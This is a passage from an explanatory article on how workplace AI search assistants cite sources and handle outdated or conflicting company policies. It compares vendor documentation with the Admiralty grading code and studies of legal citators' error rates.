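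On 31 January, Microsoft will also retire Restricted SharePoint Search, a control that limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites. Content from a company's other sites will become searchable again, so companies that used the list to keep out old records will need to archive or restrict the sites that hold them before that date.

Only 100 sites can carry the label, but a large company may have thousands, many with official rules that apply to one office or one kind of work. Readers who learn to look for the label could wrongly conclude that a page without it is unofficial, which is the implied truth effect in reverse. A company could reduce this risk by telling staff which subjects the labeled sites cover.

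### Citations, dates and conflicts in other products

When OpenAI launched its company search in October 2025, its *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* promised that every response would include citations and the extracts it drew on. It also said the system could rank sources by recency and quality, filter them by date and search several times to resolve conflicting details. If asked, for example, what goals a company had agreed for next year, the system could point out that colleagues held different views.

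The current documentation is more cautious. The feature is now a plugin. OpenAI's help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* advises users to check the source links "when an answer includes" them, and gives no rule for old or conflicting documents. A help page and a launch announcement have different purposes, so this doesn't mean the product has become worse. But a company that needs a citation under every answer shouldn't assume from the 2025 announcement that it will get one.

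Anthropic's workplace search also cites sources in its answers. Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* recommends that users add a date range to their questions and name the systems to search. A date range is useful for finding last week's emails but less useful for finding a policy, because the worker may not know when the current one came out. If the worker asks only for documents from the last three months, the search could miss both policies and return the chat message.

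Delays in updating the index can also lead to outdated answers. According to an Anthropic help page on searching Google Drive, Claude may take several hours to register that someone has changed or deleted a document. On the morning a company replaces a policy, the assistant could therefore still answer from the old, deleted file.

Whether an assistant shows citations can depend on how a company sets it up. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* announced a setting that lets administrators display source links for answers drawn from custom data stores, which are collections a company connects itself. A company that has connected its own policy database should therefore check that answers drawn from it show their sources.

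Anthropic's *Enterprise Search*, which describes a plugin for searching company tools, promises a confidence score based on how recent and authoritative the sources are. *Knowledge Synthesis*, part of the plugin's instructions to the model, ranks an official wiki above email, email above chat, and chat above drafts. It requires each answer to give the type, location, date and author of its sources and to report any disagreement between them.

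The following table compares these documents.

| Document | Citations | Dates | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch announcement | In every response | Date filters and ranking by recency | Repeated searches, and a summary of differing views |
| OpenAI, current help page | Check them when an answer includes them | No rule given | No rule given |
| Anthropic, help page | In the answer | Users can add a date range | No rule given |
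| Anthropic, plugin instructions | Required, with date and author | Recent sources raise confidence | The answer must report them |

In these documents, neither company states how often its assistant chooses the right version or reports a conflict. The table therefore shows what the companies tell users and models to do, which may differ from what happens in practice.

### How the plugin's confidence score could go wrong

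Anthropic's plugin instructions are detailed enough to apply to the hotel question. A copy on skills.sh, a site that lists instructions for AI models, bases the score on freshness × authority × agreement. Another copy, on Smithery, grades freshness on four levels, from today or yesterday to "older than a month". Sources in the oldest group should get lower confidence and a warning that they may be outdated.

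The instructions give these grades in words, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose it is December, the 2026 policy came out in January, several emails repeat the old limit, and the colleague's chat message is from last week.

| Record | Freshness | Authority | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2026 policy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Chat message | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

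The 2023 policy ranks first. Both policies are more than a month old, so they get the same freshness grade, and the emails then determine the ranking, even if they all copied the figure of 150 from the old policy. The instructions require the model to merge duplicates before it assesses confidence, which would help if it identified the emails as copies.

Anthropic's instructions also give freshness less weight for policy questions than for questions about a project's current state. That is right for an organisation like the VHA, where old rules can remain in force, but it removes one of the few clues that separate two versions of the same policy. Whether a newer document has replaced a policy matters much more than whether the policy is over a month old.

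A good model would probably see the years on the two policies and choose the newer one whatever the score. If it doesn't, the instruction to report disagreements gives the worker some protection. Miao and colleagues found that models reported conflicts more often when they had explicit rules for handling evidence, so that instruction may be the most useful one.

Instructions for using Glean, a workplace search product, address the same problem. skills.sh's *Confidence Signals* tells models to state how reliable, fresh and authoritative their sources are, and covers cases where sources conflict or the user should verify something before acting. It also tells them to vet search results first, because three good results are better than ten unvetted ones. These two instructions can work against each other, because a model that discards a contradictory chat message during vetting has no conflict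 left to report.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Both the Microsoft label and the Anthropic score combine the reliability of the source with the credibility of the information, which intelligence services have long graded separately. Under the Admiralty code, an analyst grades the source with a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the information with a number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. An improbable report from a usually reliable source would be graded B5.

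Someone who knew the company might grade the three hotel records like this:

| Record | Source | Information, as an answer about today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 policy | A, completely reliable | 2, probably true |
| 2023 policy | A, completely reliable | 5, improbable |
| Chat message | F, cannot be judged | 4, doubtful |

The two policies have the same letter because they come from the same department, and only the number shows that one of them is a poor basis for a booking. Like the letter, the label "From your organization" tells the worker where a page comes from, but many people will take it to mean that the information is right.

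Separating the two grades helps only if the grader judges each one independently. An analyst who assumes that anything from the finance department is correct will give the 2023 policy a good number as well as a good letter, so the number adds nothing. Readers could make the same mistake by looking at the A and ignoring the 5. An assistant could make this less likely by replacing the codes with two short facts, such as "issued by the finance department" and "replaced in January 2026".

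The Admiralty code was designed for reports about the world, not for rules that change on a set date, so it needs some adjustment for company records. The statement "The hotel limit is 150" should be graded 5 today, but in 2024 it would have been a 1 or 2. An assistant therefore has to grade the answer for the date the worker is asking about, instead of giving the document one permanent grade.

A grade of 1 also requires confirmation from other sources. Emails that only copied the old policy shouldn't count, so the assistant would need a record of where each email got its figure.

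### What legal citators miss

Lawyers had status labels for their sources long before companies had AI assistants. A *citator* is a service that shows how later courts have treated a case and flags it if a court has overruled or criticised it. The main American ones are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg).

These citators work from better records than most companies have, because courts publish their decisions with dates and names, and later decisions usually cite the earlier ones they discuss. Their flags are still unreliable. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three citators had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. Hellyer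 concluded that a lawyer's result depends mainly on which citator they use.

The three services agreed on negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs (15%), according to *Is it a “Good” Case?*, a notice of the review on the legal news site beSpacific. Yet the marketing slogan for Shepard's told lawyers to use it "and be sure", according to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), another version of the review.

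These figures include milder criticism as well as overrulings, so they don't mean that the citators miss a third of overruled cases. All three services made some of the most serious errors, but Hellyer found it less clear which did best on those. The true rates could also be higher, because the sample excludes any negative treatment that all three services missed.

The study is eight years old, and no newer independent measurement seems to exist. A 2025 comparison by LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, found that Shepard's provides more analysis than KeyCite, but the amount of analysis does not measure how many errors a citator makes.

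The low level of agreement does offer some hope, because it suggests that the services make different mistakes. If each made its mistakes independently of the others, all three would be right about

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{4}{27}\approx15\%$$

of the time, which matches the share of pairs on which they agreed. This is only a rough comparison, because two services can agree that a treatment is negative and still label it differently. But it is a reason to expect that a second check, made in a different way, would catch many of the errors that the first one missed.

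Suppose a company has 90 policy documents, 18 of them superseded, and a status flag catches 12 of the 18 with no false alarms. Of the 78 unflagged documents, 6 (7.7%) would then be superseded. Under the assumptions used earlier, checking is worthwhile when this share is above 5%, so answers from unflagged documents would still be worth checking. If a second, independent method caught 4 of those 6, then 2 of the 74 documents still unflagged (2.7%) would be superseded, and the worker could reasonably skip the check.

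The two methods would have to be independent. A company could ask policy owners to confirm each year which documents are in force, and separately have software look for newer versions of each document. If the software only read the status field that the owners fill in, it would miss the same outdated documents the owners missed.

An assistant can also distinguish a policy that its owner confirmed last month from one that nobody has reviewed since 2023, even if neither has a warning. Workers can use the date of the last review to judge how far to trust a policy that has no warning.

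Flags can also mislead when they are correct. Vanderbilt University's guide for law students explains that a later court may have criticised a case on a different issue from the one the lawyer cares about, so the lawyer has to read the later decision. The same problem arises when a new company policy replaces only part of an old one. A label such as "section 4 replaced by the 2026 travel policy", with a link to the new section, would be more informative than a red flag on the whole document. The assistant would also have to include that information in its answer, since the audit of legal research tools found an answer based on an overruled case even though such flags are standard in law.
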